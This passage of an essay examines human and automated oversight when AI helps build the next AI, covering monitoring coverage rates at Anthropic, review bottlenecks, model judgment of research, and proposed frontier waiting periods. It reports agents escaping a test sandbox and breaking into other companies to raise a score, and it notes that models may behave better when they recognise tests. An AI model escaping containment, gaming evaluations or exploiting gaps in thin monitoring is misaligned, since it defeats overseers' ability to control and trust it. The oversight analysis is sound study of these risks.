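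Green's own proposal also relies on legal duties. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since both would reject a rule that requires only a person's signature.

The US banking guidance gives a good description of what a reviewer needs for "effective challenge", namely expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. But the guidance is optional and doesn't cover agents. The EU has relaxed a related duty in its AI Act, which originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendments, they need only take measures to support its development.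 The stronger requirement in Article 26 still covers the people who oversee high-risk systems.

None of these provisions sets a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate. A regulator could ask for evidence of both, for example by requiring a deployer to plant 100 harmful changes a year among the real ones and report how many its reviewers caught and how long they had for each decision. If they caught 14, their true catch rate would probably be about 9% to 22%, and it would be hard to blame one reviewer for missing the next harmful change. The deployer would have to give its reviewers more time, send them fewer changes or stop claiming that human review made the system safe.

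## Review when AI helps build the next AI

AI laboratories also run a feedback loop, in which the persistent update can be a whole new model. The current model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results to help build its successor, which then takes over this work. A fault in a new model can therefore affect both its users and the models built after it.

### How much of the work Claude does

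In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Writing code is only part of building a model, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI leads the work, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In over 90% of the work, it did at least large portions of the task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

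Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure, because small rating errors couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

Human supervision also covers less than the term suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A program checks every action before it runs, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate program flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see at most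 about one in a million through this process, though staff also see some of the work they supervise directly. As with the approval rates in Claude Code, the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

### Why review becomes the limiting step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

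1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Suppose writing code takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the whole process becomes only 3.3 times faster, and review takes two-thirds of the new total. Even if writing took no time, the process could be at most five times faster.

Human code review became the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read their share at the same pace. Few can do that, so engineers presumably read faster, read less or leave more of the reading to programs to keep the review queue short.

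### Where results are easy to measure

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks researchers should remove themselves from the loop wherever an objective measure exists. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months adjusting the training setup for GPT-2, a small language model, by hand when an agent found improvements he had missed in one night. Some of the adjustments affected one another, which makes them hard for a person to find one at a time but easy to find with a systematic search.

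There is a strong argument for letting AI adjust a training setup without a person approving each change. The setup has a natural score, such as how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a bad change wastes only a little computing time. Approving each one would slow the search without preventing much harm. Someone still has to choose the score and check it on fresh data, because automated gates can accept changes that scored well through luck or loopholes.

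But in the same interview, Karpathy says he doesn't expect the gains in coding and other easily checked tasks to carry over smoothly to tasks that are harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." Choosing which research to do is one of these softer tasks, and a wrong choice can waste months.

### Whether models can judge research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted 93 proposals written by people, then write new proposals in answer to these and other questions. Experienced safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

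The researchers often disagreed with one another:

| Judgments included | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

The last row describes the 92 pairs in the final test. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of them, and most other models scored close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Even the 60% could be partly luck. A model that guessed would get at least 55 pairs right about 4% of the time, and the best of ten models guessing independently would do that well about a third of the time.

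Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the strongest models on general agent tests, so skill at those tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment of research. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which makes the models hard to rank. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

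The test measures agreement with experts, who can share the same mistakes. The 77% also comes from pairs that the experts found relatively clear. On ordinary proposals, two experts who hadn't talked to each other agreed barely more often than chance, which is a reason to doubt a single human reviewer as well as a model. The easiest improvement in the study was to have reviewers discuss their disagreements.

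*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose approach appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models generally hadn't found good ideas that people missed.

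However, an internal Anthropic experiment, also described by The Next Web, tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an ongoing experiment may be easier than judging a whole proposal, because the model can see the results so far. If so, a laboratory could reasonably let AI make daily decisions before letting it choose the research direction.

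### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers warned of a real risk that AI will develop faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

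The letter asks for the means to slow down later, a much smaller request than slowing down now. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise refers to "some point in the future". A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training in response.

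In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require frontier companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and internal evaluators, and would limit models whose capabilities grow without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release.

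The new element is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

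### How much delay a waiting period causes

A wait of 60 days doesn't delay progress by 60 days, because the laboratory can go on working with its older model. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times faster. In a wait of *w* days, the laboratory does work that would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model, so the real delay is:

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
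|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The formula supports the comparison because the wait slows progress little when a new model adds little, and most when the loop is speeding up sharply. The wait also limits how often one model can start helping to build the next. With a 60-day wait, that could happen at most about six times a year.

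The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a dangerous level of capability is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six of the proposed law's waits would add at most 360 to 540 days, but only 180 to 270 if each new model doubled the speed of research. So Häggström is right that 14 days is too short, and if research did speed up that much, even the proposed law would need its other limits, or longer waits, to gain a year.

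### Capture, rivals and lost benefits

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Brivael Le Pogam's version of this criticism. Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that large laboratories with plenty of lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out, and that nobody would check the officials who could stop a model.

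The objection is stronger against the licensing of tests than against the wait. The wait would tend to shrink the leaders' advantage, because smaller companies would be exempt and a company only catching up with existing models might never have to wait. Tests and thresholds are easier for a company to shape in its own favor, and they may also be weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk reports and doubts that a law could stop a company from writing one that satisfies the rules without being candid. He also thinks the evaluators now inside laboratories have less access than the companies first promised.

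Rivals who don't wait are a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a game in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each player gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Amodei, US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one laboratory alone waited 60 to 90 days for each model, and each model doubled the speed of research, it would fall three to four and a half months behind over three generations, enough to lose the lead.

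A US law would solve this among American companies but not between countries. After six generations, the delay would be 6 to 9 months, which is much of the US lead over China. Amodei proposes combining the law with tighter chip export controls and seeking an agreement with China. Neither government seemed eager in September. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

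Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a better model would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, a 30-day delay would mean about 49,000 more deaths. But the waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to help build the next one. A biologist could use the model during the wait if the company had released it, so Anthropic's pause on releases does more to delay immediate medical benefits. The wait would delay the benefits of later models.

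### What reviewers could find in the time

A waiting period is useful only if people get useful work done during it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what Amodei wants from a slower pace, including better monitoring, alignment research, tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Time clearly helps with some of this. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. It is also moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

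Hidden faults are harder to find in a new model than in a refund rule, because reviewers can't simply read a model's weights and current interpretability methods are limited. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI released at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

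More observation wouldn't solve this. The refund agent has 500 conversations a day, so a rare fault could take months to appear. Anthropic's agents make over a billion decisions a month, so a fault that occurred once in 300 million decisions would probably appear within the month. It would be hard to recognise, though, because people reviewing 50 cases a week would examine only about 640 in a 90-day wait.

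Under the cost rule, whether a review is worth the delay depends heavily on its catch rate. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost $300 billion, which is an expected loss of $15 billion, and each day of waiting costs $50 million in lost benefits. A 75-day wait costs $3.75 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 25% of the expected loss. A 14-day wait needs to prevent only about 5%, but it gives reviewers less time to find faults. These figures are invented, apart from the scale of the damage, and money is a poor measure of a permanent loss of control over AI.

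A wait can still help when reviewers find nothing, because some faults show up in use. The chargebacks in Floyd's refund example were climbing three weeks after release, after a 14-day wait would have ended but well before the end of a 60-day one. Finding a fault early matters because a laboratory can withdraw a model much more cleanly before it has helped to build another. Afterwards, restoring the old model would not remove the code, training data and research decisions that the faulty one contributed. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's fear that rare misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, growing "more frequent but less understood". If someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them, withdrawing the model may be impossible.

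The refund agent's team can test its reviewers by planting bad rules, and a laboratory could run a similar test with models. It could train 20 small models, hide a known fault in ten of them, and count how many of the ten its reviewers identified within 14, 60 and 90 days. If they found two by day 14 and seven by day 60, the longer wait would be easy to justify. If the count was still two at day 90, more time would add little until the reviewers had better tools.
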